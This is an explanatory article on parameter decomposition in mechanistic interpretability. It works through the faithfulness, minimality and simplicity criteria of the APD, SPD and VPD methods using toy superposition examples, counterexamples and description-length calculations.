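# Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity as criteria for parameter decomposition

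## What it means to decompose a network's weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split the numbers a neural network has learned into parts, in the hope that each part does one job. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the approach in its present form in January 2025, along with three criteria for a good split: faithfulness, minimality and simplicity.

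### Weights, activations and rank

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a set of learned numbers called biases, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of the weight matrices are the network's weights, which are learned during training and then stay the same for every input. A layer's outputs are its neurons, and the values they take on a particular input are its activations, which change from input to input. A layer with *d* neurons has a *d*-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to a point in it.

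The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. A rank-one matrix can be written as uvᵀ. Its output lies along u and is proportional to the input's component along v, so researchers say that it reads v and writes u. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. A rotation of a plane, for instance, has rank two because its output depends on two independent input directions.

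Understanding a network piece by piece requires deciding what the pieces are. The architecture offers some obvious candidates, such as neurons, whole layers and attention heads (the units of a language model that move information between positions in a text). None of these corresponds neatly to a single computation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one representation may be spread across many neurons, several heads or more than one layer. Neuroscientists ran into a similar problem. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow. A neuron-by-neuron account of an artificial network would be accurate, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that it would be far longer than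 necessary and that each of its units would mix several functions.

### Why weights rather than activations

Most work on the problem has focused on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns a list of directions in one layer's activation space, usually many more than the layer has neurons. On any input, a few of these directions add up to roughly the layer's activations. A transcoder uses the same kind of list to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, credit these methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent.

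The Apollo researchers had nonetheless grown dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey, a member of the group known for early work on them, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the new method grew partly out of problems he kept noticing with sparse autoencoders. They leave significant reconstruction errors. The directions they find also depend on how many the researcher allows, since allowing more breaks one feature into several finer ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Their training rewards sparsity, which may stop tracking interpretability when pushed far enough. They also don't explain why the directions are arranged as they are. In one sparse autoencoder, the direction for Einstein lay close to directions for physics, for German things and for famous people. Braun and colleagues suspect that the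 network applies the same physics-related computations to everything along the physics direction, in which case the explanation lies in the weights.

A more general complaint is that activations are the results of a network's computations, not the computations themselves. Even a perfect list of directions for two successive layers would not explain how the first set produces the second, and nothing in the training of a sparse autoencoder makes those connections few or simple. Transcoders partly address this by modelling the step between layers, but they use a different kind of function from the one in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that, because of this mismatch, someone who understands the transcoder still does not know which weights to edit for a predictable change in behaviour, or whether the explanation will hold on unfamiliar data. Researchers have also found it hard to use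 the same activation-based method on both attention layers and the other layers of a language model.

Better training might reduce some of these faults, especially the reconstruction errors, but it would not remove the mismatch, which comes from replacing the layer with something else.

The alternative is to decompose the weights directly. A network's weights, listed in one long row, form a single vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight. Even the small language model in the 2026 paper has about 67 million parameters. The trained network to be decomposed is called the target network. Parameter components are vectors in the same space that should sum to the target network's weights. Each component is therefore a full set of weights, many of them perhaps zero, that one could load into the architecture and run.

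Braun and colleagues give several reasons to look in parameter space for mechanisms, their word for the distinct steps in the computation a network has learned. Training stores everything the network learns in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to start. A single mechanism should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and the target network's vector, which does everything the network does. A vector in parameter space can have nonzero entries in many neurons, heads and layers at once, so a mechanism need not fit inside any one of them. The space also allows for superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A component can have rank above one, so it can act on several dimensions together, as a rotation does.

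Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across several layers, but together they form one vector. When an input draws on the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On any other input, ablating the vector (scaling it down, partly or to zero) should not change the output.

This shows that parameter space has enough room for mechanisms, but not that real networks store them as vectors that add up. Braun and colleagues call that assumption parameter linearity and treat it as an empirical question for networks beyond toy size.

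### The three criteria

There are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others, and most of them explain nothing. The three criteria narrow the options. Braun and colleagues motivate them by the principle that the shortest description of something is the best.

- Faithfulness requires the components to sum to the target network's weights, which ties the decomposition to the computations this network performs and not to those of some other network with the same behaviour.
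- Minimality requires that as few components as possible be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input, which should yield specialised components with distinct roles.
- Simplicity requires each component to involve as little computational machinery as possible, in practice a low total rank across few matrices, so that components come out as single steps and not as bundles of steps.

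The 2026 paper calls the first criterion parameter-faithfulness, which distinguishes it from a stricter condition on ablation that the paper adds as a fourth criterion.

The criteria can conflict. In his conversation with Filan, Sharkey gives the example of a decomposition whose only component is the entire network. This decomposition is perfectly faithful, and it is as minimal as possible because every input uses exactly one component, but it is exactly as complicated as the network it is supposed to explain. Cutting the network into rank-one pieces makes each component simpler but can make the decomposition less minimal. If a mechanism has rank ten, every input that uses it needs ten components instead of one.

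Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, accordingly decide how much each property matters and look for the components with the lowest overall loss. In the original method the loss has this form:

L = L(faithfulness) + β · L(minimality) + α · L(simplicity)

Each term grows as the components fall short of one criterion, and the researchers choose the coefficients β and α. The 2026 method has five terms, each with a coefficient. The resulting decomposition is therefore the best compromise for one setting of the coefficients, and a different setting can give a different decomposition of the same network.

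### Five features in two dimensions

A very small network shows what the criteria ask for. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and the parameter decomposition papers use it as their first test. The version here takes five input features, each with a value between 0 and 1 and most of them zero at any time. It compresses them into two dimensions and then tries to restore them:

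output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and the network uses it twice, once to compress and once, transposed, to expand. Column *i* of W is the direction that stands for feature *i* in the two-dimensional middle layer. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so five must overlap. When the inputs are sparse enough, training often spaces the columns evenly, like the corners of a regular pentagon. With columns of length 1, and the first pointing along the horizontal axis, that gives:

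```
W = [ 1    0.309   −0.809   −0.809    0.309 ]
    [ 0    0.951    0.588   −0.588   −0.951 ]
```

The natural candidates for this network's mechanisms are five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros everywhere else. They sum to W. Each has rank one, because it maps a single input feature to a single direction in the plane. The second, for example, is the column (0.309, 0.951) multiplied by the row (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Braun and colleagues leave the biases whole and treat them as one extra component that is always on.

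To check minimality, suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The full network first computes column 1's overlap with each of the five columns: 1 with itself, 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the two far corners. It then adds the bias, about −0.31 for every feature, and applies ReLU. If we replace W with the first component alone in both places it occurs, the other four columns become zero, so their overlaps with column 1 are zero too.

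| Output for | Full W: overlap | With bias | After ReLU | One component: overlap | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Features 2 and 5 | 0.309 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |
| Features 3 and 4 | −0.809 | −1.119 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |

The outputs agree, so one component out of five is enough for this input. In the compressing step, the other four read features whose value is zero, so they contribute nothing. In the expanding step they do contribute, because the directions overlap, but the bias and ReLU remove what they add.

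An output of 0.69 is a poor approximation of 1, but rescaling the weights and bias easily fixes this. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that multiplying W by √α and the bias by α multiplies every output by α. Columns of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45 would raise the output to 1 and keep the agreement exact.

Training settles on slightly different values. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the pentagon at which the training loss is stationary when one feature is active at a time. Its columns have length 1.170 and its bias is −0.282. For an input of 1, the full network then returns 1.09 for the active feature and 0.14 for each neighbour, whereas the single component returns 1.09 for the active feature and zero for the rest. For inputs below about two thirds, the full network also returns zero for the neighbours,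 and the two outputs agree exactly. This is why Braun and colleagues describe the outputs as only "almost identical".

The agreement also depends on sparse inputs. In the earlier case with columns of length 1, if features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions largely cancel and the sum points towards the corner between them. The full network then returns 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for everything else. Components 1 and 3 alone return zero for every feature, and adding component 2 restores the match. A component can therefore count as needed on an input that does not contain its feature, because the components have to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes.

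Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot find these five. Its pieces must read mutually perpendicular directions and write mutually perpendicular directions, so there can be no more of them than the rank of the matrix, which is two here. For the pentagon, the two pieces could be the top row of W and the bottom row, but any other pair of perpendicular axes would work equally well because the pentagon extends equally far in every direction.

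Nearly every input needs both rows. For example, when only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the top row by itself gives at most 0.309 before the bias, so the network returns only zeros. The bottom row by itself gives 0.59 for feature 2 and a false 0.25 for feature 3. The other decomposition has five components instead of two, but each of these single-feature inputs uses only one of them.

Both splits sum exactly to W. The five pieces are preferable because the inputs are sparse and a ReLU follows, information that W alone does not contain. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to a singular value decomposition that allows more pieces than the rank and chooses them by their effects further downstream, including through nonlinearities.

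## Faithfulness: why the parts must sum to the weights, and why that is not enough

Written out for target weights θ* and parameter components P₁ to P_C, the faithfulness criterion is

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training rarely reaches exact equality, so Braun and colleagues penalise the squared error, added up over every weight *i*:

L(faithfulness) = Σᵢ (θ*ᵢ − (P₁ᵢ + P₂ᵢ + … + P_Cᵢ))²

If the target has a weight of 0.8 and its two components contribute 0.5 and 0.2, the missing 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the 2025 successor to the original method, divides the same loss by the number of weights.

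The formula depends only on the sum of the components, not on any inputs. Adding 5 to a weight in one component therefore makes no difference if 5 is subtracted from the same weight in another. A component can also combine weights in any proportion. Filan found it odd that a mechanism could be three times one weight minus two times another. Sharkey replied that researchers can't assume which directions in parameter space are the basic ones. If individual neurons are the basic directions in a network, he would expect the method to find them.

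### Different weights, same behaviour

Researchers also use "faithfulness" for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that together perform some task. A circuit is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match those of the whole network. Braun and colleagues point out that summing to the weights is stricter. Components that sum to θ* must behave like the target when all of them are switched on, because together they are the target, but a network can match the target's outputs without having the same weights.

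For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every input, because ReLU(2a) = 2·ReLU(a). Components that sum to the altered weights would reproduce the target network's behaviour perfectly but still fail the faithfulness criterion.

A replacement that gets the same outputs by a different method is a more serious worry than a rescaled neuron, which hardly changes the computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list, and sees no guarantee that a transcoder learns the algorithm of the layer it replaces. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders, which can write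 to several later layers at once, turn a circuit with many successive steps into a sum of one-step circuits that produces the same behaviour without the intermediate steps.

Requiring the parts to sum exactly to the weights rules out such a swap. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter components as a different set of coordinates for the target model's weights, whereas a transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and can represent functions that the layer cannot.

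### The feature-splitting argument

Braun and colleagues also expected that requiring the parts to sum to the weights would prevent feature splitting. They imagine a layer that applies a single linear map to a *d*-dimensional space. A transcoder describes the map with latents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. With more latents, each can cover a narrower range of inputs, so fewer are active at a time and the errors shrink. The number of latents can keep growing, even though the layer applies only one map.

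A parameter decomposition can represent the whole map as one component of rank *d*. Braun and colleagues argue that adding components could not lower the losses further, because the components would no longer sum to the target's weights.

This argument is incomplete. Extra components break the sum only if no other component compensates for them, and the faithfulness loss does not prevent this compensation.

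### An exact sum that explains nothing

The appendix to the same paper contains a counterexample that exploits this gap. Take a large set of expert networks, each specialised in one of the target's tasks but unrelated to the way the target performs it. Use their weights as components P₁ to P_C₋₁, and let the last component be whatever is left over:

P_C = θ* − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C₋₁)

The components sum exactly to the weights by construction. On any input, the relevant expert gives the right output by itself, so one component is enough. But the same experts would work equally well for any other network with the same architecture and skills, and only the leftover would differ.

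In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine an extreme version of this idea, in which every training input has its own component, chosen only to give the right output on that input. Together, the components would form a giant lookup table, which one could build without examining the target's internals and which would not generalise to new inputs.

A layer that returns its two-dimensional input unchanged has the 2×2 identity as its weight matrix. The natural decomposition is a single component of rank two, the identity itself. A false decomposition starts from four projections, onto the lines at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each projection has rank one and keeps only the part of the input that lies along its line.

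```
0°:  [ 1   0 ]    45°:  [ 0.5   0.5 ]    90°:  [ 0   0 ]    135°:  [  0.5  −0.5 ]
     [ 0   0 ]          [ 0.5   0.5 ]          [ 0   1 ]           [ −0.5   0.5 ]
```

These four add up to twice the identity. A fifth component equal to minus the identity, the filler, makes the sum exact.

Suppose every input lies along one of the four lines. The matching projection then returns the input unchanged, so each input needs one component of rank one. The natural decomposition also needs one component, but of rank two. The false decomposition therefore does equally well on minimality and better on simplicity. The filler also has rank two, but this does not increase the simplicity penalty in Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the original method, because that penalty counts only the components that are active on the input.

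Like a transcoder, the false decomposition can split without limit. If inputs can point in any direction, the nearest of the four projections misses up to 38% of an input's length. Eight evenly spaced projections reduce this to 20%. They add up to four times the identity, so adding a filler of minus three times the identity brings the sum back to the identity. Splitting further only requires a larger filler.

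### Ablating in any combination

The false decomposition looks good because the test so far has compared only two settings, one with every component on and one with only the active component on. Other settings reveal that it is false. For the input (1, 0), which lies along the 0° line, the correct output is (1, 0).

| Components switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| All five | (1, 0) |
| 0° only | (1, 0) |
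| 0° and filler | (0, 0) |
| 0° and 45° | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 0°, 45° and 135° | (2, 0) |

Switching the filler back on wipes out the answer, which would not happen if the filler played no part in processing this input.

Braun and colleagues accordingly adopt a stricter definition of an inactive component. Multiply each component P_c by a factor γ_c, and start with every factor at 1, which gives the target network. Then keep the active components at 1 and lower the others to 0, in any order and at any relative speed. At every point along the way, the output on input x must stay approximately the same:

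f(x | γ₁P₁ + γ₂P₂ + … + γ_C P_C) ≈ f(x | θ*)

Here f(x | θ) is the network's output on x when its weights are θ. The factors can fall along any path, so the condition covers every combination of partial ablations of the inactive components.

Partial ablation is not enough unless the components can also be ablated in different combinations. If all four inactive components in the identity example shrink at the same rate, the output stays at (1, 0). This is because in any purely linear layer, the output at each intermediate point is a weighted average of the outputs with the components fully on and fully off, and here both are (1, 0). Separate ablations catch the problem, because only 4 of the 16 ways to switch the four components fully on or off give the right output. In those 4, the 45° projection, the 135° projection and the filler are either all on or all off.

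A decomposition into only the 0° and 90° projections passes the test. On the input (1, 0), the 90° projection outputs zero however it is scaled, so ablating it doesn't change the result. The five components of the pentagon network also pass when only one feature is active, because shrinking a neighbouring feature's component only reduces an overlap that the bias and ReLU already remove.

Under the same condition, two components that cancel each other also count as active. Suppose one adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would count as inactive in a test that ablates all the supposedly inactive components together. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so both are active under the stricter definition. In the counterexamples with a leftover component, the leftover similarly cancels the combined effect of all the supposedly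 inactive components on each input.

SPD makes the condition a matter of degree. Bushnaq and colleagues give each subcomponent, a rank-one piece of one weight matrix, a causal importance between 0 and 1 on each input. The subcomponent can take any strength from its importance up to 1 without changing the output. If its importance is 0.3, it can vary between 0.3 and 1. It must stay fully on if its importance is 1, and can take any strength from 0 to 1 if its importance is 0.

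Nobody can check every combination, because there are infinitely many. APD instead relies on attributions, which use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. In a linear layer, a component's attribution is proportional to the length of the output it produces alone. This works well on the identity example. For an input along one of the four lines, the filler's attribution equals that of the correct projection, and with eight projections it is three times as large. The filler would therefore rank among the most important components on every input, even though the false decomposition needs it to be inactive. Gradients are less dependable in nonlinear networks, and Braun and colleagues warn that they can miss large effects, for instance in an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one position.

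### Parameter-faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness

The APD paper lists faithfulness as a single criterion and states the ablation condition in its appendix, where it defines an inactive component. The 2026 paper that introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) makes the ablation condition a separate criterion, alongside the exact sum, which it calls parameter-faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if, on any input, every subset of components that includes the causally important ones is enough to compute the output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the approach to chosen subsets of data, also lists the sum and the ablation condition separately.

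Parameter faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness do not imply each other. The projections and filler are parameter-faithful but not mechanistically faithful. Conversely, if the rescaled ReLU network from earlier has a decomposition that preserves its outputs under every ablation, that decomposition also preserves the target's outputs, but it sums to the rescaled weights instead of the target's.

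VPD makes the sum exact by defining a leftover for each weight matrix, called a Δ-component, as the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The counterexamples use the same device, but VPD makes it harmless by always giving the Δ-component a causal importance of zero, which means the network must give the same output whether the leftover is present, absent or partly present. A leftover equal to minus the identity would fail this requirement, because removing it would change the output. Since training never satisfies the requirement perfectly, and a Δ-component can have a high rank, VPD also penalises its size.

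With this stricter requirement, the feature-splitting argument works. According to the 2026 paper, the ablation condition, not the sum, prevents a decomposition from breaking general machinery into many specialised pieces. Each piece would have to be harmless on all the inputs that belong to the others, and the overlapping projections are not.

Bushnaq and colleagues also want mechanistic faithfulness because it lets explanations of single inputs be combined. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another. If the components outside each set can be ablated in any combination without much changing the output on its input, the two sets together give approximately the right output on both inputs. One could then merge explanations step by step, from single inputs to a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole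 network. The false decomposition of the identity fails at the first merger. The 0° projection explains the input (1, 0) and the 45° projection explains (1, 1), but together they turn (1, 0) into (1.5, 0.5).

### Why complete robustness would be too strict

Taken literally, the condition must hold even for the worst possible ablation. According to the VPD paper, this would exclude decompositions that most people would consider correct. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can contain more circuits than neurons and use only a few of them on any input. The unused circuits still add a little interference, but their contributions are unrelated and mostly cancel, so the total stays small.

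Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with random signs. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically around 0.1. An adversary can undo this cancellation by ablating every circuit with a negative contribution, which brings the total to about 5 and could easily change the network's answer. Under complete robustness, the decomposition would have to count many of these unused circuits as causally important.

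Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish systematic defects from noise. In their example, someone tries to remove a network's knowledge of biology by ablating the components that matter only in biological contexts. This choice of components is unrelated to the interference on some non-biological input, so it is very unlikely to match the pattern of that interference. If it did, the edited network would misbehave on that input and few others, whereas a systematic defect would make it misbehave on many unrelated inputs. So VPD searches for ablations that are harmful across inputs, not for ones tailored to a single input.

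How much robustness is enough remains unsettled, and the authors say they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest considering the ablations that people would realistically perform when studying or editing a network, and the inputs they care about. That is sensible for practical work, but mechanistic faithfulness then depends on the purpose. A decomposition could be good enough for removing a network's knowledge of biology but not for reverse engineering the whole network.

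VPD's version is also stricter than the definition, because it ablates rank-one subcomponents separately. If two of them belong to one rank-two mechanism, the definition requires only that the mechanism be safe to scale down as a whole. The authors do not yet know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

### Do mechanisms add up?

Braun and colleagues include the ablation condition in parameter linearity, their assumption that mechanisms sum to the network's weights. Parameter decomposition can recover a unique set of mechanisms only if the mechanisms the network does not use on a given input can also be ablated in any combination.

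The theoretical support comes from mathematical constructions of computation in superposition, including one Bushnaq and Mendel published in 2024. These constructions sum the weights of many circuits into one network, which then performs more computations than it has neurons. The circuits satisfy the ablation condition up to an error about as large as the noise that superposition already causes. Braun and colleagues see this as a tentative reason to expect the same of circuits in real networks that compute in superposition.

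The constructions show that a network can work this way, but not that training produces such networks. Parameter linearity approximately holds in the APD paper's networks, but these are all toy models. Finding a decomposition that meets both conditions is also not enough, since the entire network as a single component always meets them. The assumption is useful only if real networks also have decompositions that pass the ablation test with most components inactive on most inputs.

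## Minimality and simplicity: counting the bits a network uses

Braun and colleagues use minimality and simplicity to rule out the entire network as a single component. They derive both criteria from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Statisticians use this principle, for example, to decide how many coefficients a curve should have. Extra coefficients reduce the errors left to describe but take up bits themselves, so the best curve is the one with the fewest total bits for coefficients and errors.

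### Names and strengths

APD applies the principle to the network's computation on a single input. The description covers which components affected the output and how strongly. Suppose there are C components, and recording the strength of one takes α bits. A list of all the strengths, including the zeros, takes C·α bits. A list of only the active components, each with its index and strength, is usually shorter. An index from 1 to C takes log₂ C bits, so an active component of rank one takes log₂ C + α bits.

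With C = 1024 and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits on every input. The shorter list takes 18 bits per active component, or 180 bits if ten are active. It remains shorter as long as no more than 455 components are active.

A component of higher rank counts as several rank-one pieces that share a name but have separate strengths. If it extends over several weight matrices, its ranks in all of them count. Adding up the costs of the active components gives:

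description length = log₂ C · (number of active components) + α · (total rank of the active components)

Minimality means keeping the number of active components low, and simplicity means keeping their total rank low. APD's loss uses a coefficient β in place of log₂ C.

For the pentagon network from the first section, an input with only feature 2 active has these costs at α = 8:

| Decomposition of W | C | Active components | Total rank | Bits |
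|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| Top row and bottom row | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 16 = 18 |
| Five single columns | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 + 8 = 10.3 |

The five columns are the shorter description on average only because the inputs are sparse. When two features are active, the columns take at least 20.6 bits, more than the whole matrix. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, each feature is active 5% of the time, and most inputs have no active feature and take no bits. The columns therefore average about 2.6 bits per input, and the whole matrix about 3.6. If features were active more than about a fifth of the time, the whole matrix would be the shorter description.

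Both terms are necessary. Without the term for rank, the whole matrix would take no bits as a single component, since there would be only one name to choose from. If the count left out names, splitting a multidimensional mechanism would not increase the total. For example, a rotation of the plane would take 16 bits either as one component of rank two or as two rank-one pieces along any pair of perpendicular axes. In his conversation with Filan, Sharkey gives the days of the week as an example of a multidimensional object, which can lie in a circle in a network's activation space. Seven directions could describe them, but an operation on the circle is easier to understand as one step in two dimensions.

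The formula counts components per input, which puzzled Filan. A decomposition that uses components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another counts as using three, even if both inputs rely on the same machinery. Sharkey replied that sharing is desirable and that training should pull both sets towards the machinery the network uses. The formula does little to encourage this, because doubling C adds only one bit per active component, so the ablation condition has to provide most of the protection against duplicates.

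### When two pieces become one

Suppose two rank-one pieces always act together, again with C = 1024 and α = 8. Describing them as separate components takes 36 bits: 20 for their names and 16 for their strengths. Describing them as one rank-two component takes 26 bits, because the description includes only one name.

Most pairs act together only some of the time. Merging them then has a price, because the description gives both strengths even when one piece is idle. Let q be the share of inputs on which both act, out of all the inputs on which at least one does. The average costs over those inputs are:

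separate: (1 + q) · (log₂ C + α)

merged: log₂ C + 2α

Merging therefore pays when

q > α / (α + log₂ C)

which is 8/18, or 44%. If both pieces act on 30 inputs out of 100, separate components cost 130 × 18 = 2,340 bits and a merged component costs 2,600. If both act on 60, the separate components cost 2,880 and merging is worthwhile.

So α sets the resolution of the decomposition. The threshold for merging is 17% at α = 2 and 76% at α = 32. At α = 0, as Braun and colleagues point out, everything merges back into the target network, and as α grows without limit, every component has rank one. The threshold also falls as C grows, because names get longer and sharing one saves more bits. With about a million components and α = 8, it falls to 29%.

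Nothing in the network determines α. The choice matters little for pieces that almost always or almost never act together, because they are grouped the same way over a wide range of values. But a pair that acts together half the time counts as one mechanism at α = 8 and two at α = 32. For such pairs, it is hard to claim that the method has found the network's own mechanisms rather than ones at a resolution the researchers chose.

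Filan hoped the principle would settle choices like this, as it does for curves. Sharkey answered that researchers must first fix some quantities, such as the acceptable error and the level of simplicity, before asking how short the rest can be. He expected a range of best trade-offs and doubted that there is a single best decomposition. He was also unsure whether networks have true mechanisms to discover or whether a decomposition is just the shortest explanation available.

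The same choice arises in VPD, which learns rank-one subcomponents and can then group them by description length. Bushnaq and colleagues originally planned to decide how often subcomponents must act together to be grouped, then work out α from that, reversing the calculation above. They say they did not explore other values of α very carefully, because most subcomponents were easy to interpret without grouping.

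### How APD approximates the count

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, but the number of active components and their rank jump from one whole number to the next. APD replaces both with approximations. For minimality, it takes three steps:

1. Run the target network on an input and compute each component's attribution, its estimated effect on the output.
2. Keep the k components with the largest attributions, switch off the others and run the network again.
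3. Adjust the components that stayed on so that the second output moves closer to the target's.

For component P_c and outputs f_o, the attribution is:

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (Σᵢ ∂f_o/∂θᵢ · P_cᵢ)² )

The inner sum estimates how much each output would change if the component were removed, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate. Computing it takes one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) per output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs.

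The prediction can be badly wrong when the gradient changes as the component is removed. In an attention head, a function called softmax turns scores into shares of attention. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0, and a single component supplies the whole 10. The first position then receives 99.995% of the attention. Removing the component would make the scores equal and cut that share to 50%, but the gradient-based prediction is a drop of about 0.05 percentage points. APD could therefore switch off a component that the head depends on.

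The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two runs. Since k fixes how many components stay on, the loss measures only how closely that many can reproduce the full network's output. APD applies k to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. For the pentagon network, Braun and colleagues kept 432 components on across 2,048 inputs, an average of 0.21 per input.

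If k is too large, one mechanism can spread over several components, and if it is too small, several mechanisms can end up in one component. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values of k that recovered mechanisms they already knew, which is impossible for a network nobody understands. Braun and colleagues also tried replacing k with a penalty on a power of every attribution, but this worked less well for reasons they could not identify.

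The components that stay on can also produce the right output by computing it differently from the target. For some networks, Braun and colleagues therefore also train the second run to match some of the target's hidden activations. Matching all of them would be too strict, because the active components would then have to reproduce the interference that unused components are expected to add, which a nonlinearity later filters out. How much to match is still an open problem.

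For simplicity, APD replaces rank with a sum based on singular values, which are the strengths of the pieces in a singular value decomposition. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values above zero. During training this count is of little use, because small errors make almost all of them nonzero. APD instead raises each singular value λ to a power p, usually below 1, and adds up the results, a quantity related to the Schatten norm:

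L(simplicity) = Σ λᵖ, over all matrices of the active components

With p = 0.5, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.0001 scores 1.01, close to its practical rank of one, and a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 scores 2. APD stores each component as a sum of rank-one pieces and uses the sizes of those pieces in place of the singular values, to avoid a full singular value decomposition at every training step.

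Unlike rank, this score depends on a matrix's strength. At p = 0.5, reducing a matrix to a quarter of its strength halves the score, so the loss is lower for weak components as well as simple ones. The value of p also determines whether the loss discourages splitting components. At p = 0.5, splitting a rank-one piece of strength 1 into two active halves raises the score from 1 to 1.41. At p = 1, the value Braun and colleagues used for the pentagon network, the score stays at 1.

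### Why rank should cost anything

APD computes only one attribution per component, whatever its rank. A list of these attributions would take log₂ C + α bits for each active component, so a component of rank two would take 18 bits in the example, not 26. Merging two pieces would then shorten the description even if they acted together only once, and the decomposition would collapse into a single component again. The derivation gives simplicity only if the description includes a strength for every rank-one piece.

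The separate strengths exist in a sense, because the predicted change in each output is the sum of the predictions for the component's rank-one pieces. But to rerun the network with the active components, someone needs to know only which components are active. The derivation gives no reason why anyone would need the separate strengths. Until it does, simplicity is better seen as a sensible extra requirement than as a consequence of the principle.

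Rank is also a rough measure of how much machinery a component contains. Filan noted that, by this measure, the identity is as simple as a complicated rotation with rescaling if both act on the same number of dimensions. Rank also depends on how a computation is spread over layers. In a network where every layer reads from and adds to the same shared set of activations, a mechanism might compute one function of one feature with four neurons. If the neurons are all in one layer, the mechanism needs one rank-one piece to feed them and another to pass on their results. If two of them are in a later layer, it needs four pieces, and the bit count rises from 26 to 42 even though the mechanism does essentially the same thing.

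Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores such differences. They think APD can still find components that span many layers, but may have more difficulty doing so. In a two-layer network they built by hand, some components included weights that belonged to other components, and they name this bias as one possible cause. They speculatively suggest replacing rank with a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss.

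### Mechanisms that are always on

Two mechanisms that act on exactly the same inputs have q = 100%, so merging them saves a name at any value of α. Filan raised this problem using the example of a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer both work whenever the car is on, so APD might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on what the car is supposed to do. If the aim is only to get from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it changes nothing, so the two can be separated. Filan concluded that the inputs have to be diverse enough to include cases where only one mechanism matters.

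But a few such cases would not be enough to keep the two separate. At a threshold of 44%, they stay separate only if one acts without the other on more than 56% of the inputs on which either acts. A mechanic's occasional tests of the speedometer would be too rare among thousands of ordinary drives. The result therefore depends on how common the informative inputs are, not just on whether the data include them.

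Some networks may have no informative inputs. Sharkey thinks that networks trained on modular addition or on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups might use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would return the original network. He said he was willing to accept this, since such networks differ greatly from language models.

A mechanism that is always active causes difficulties only when other distinct mechanisms are always active too. Sharkey imagines a version of the pentagon network with a rotation between the compressing and expanding steps. Every input with an active feature uses the whole rotation, so the rotation should come out as one component of rank two. The features keep their own components because each is active on only a few inputs.

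### One rank, several jobs

A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind there is by APD's measure, yet it can still combine unrelated jobs. Suppose eight circuits read different directions v₁ to v₈ but all write the same direction u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which again has rank one.

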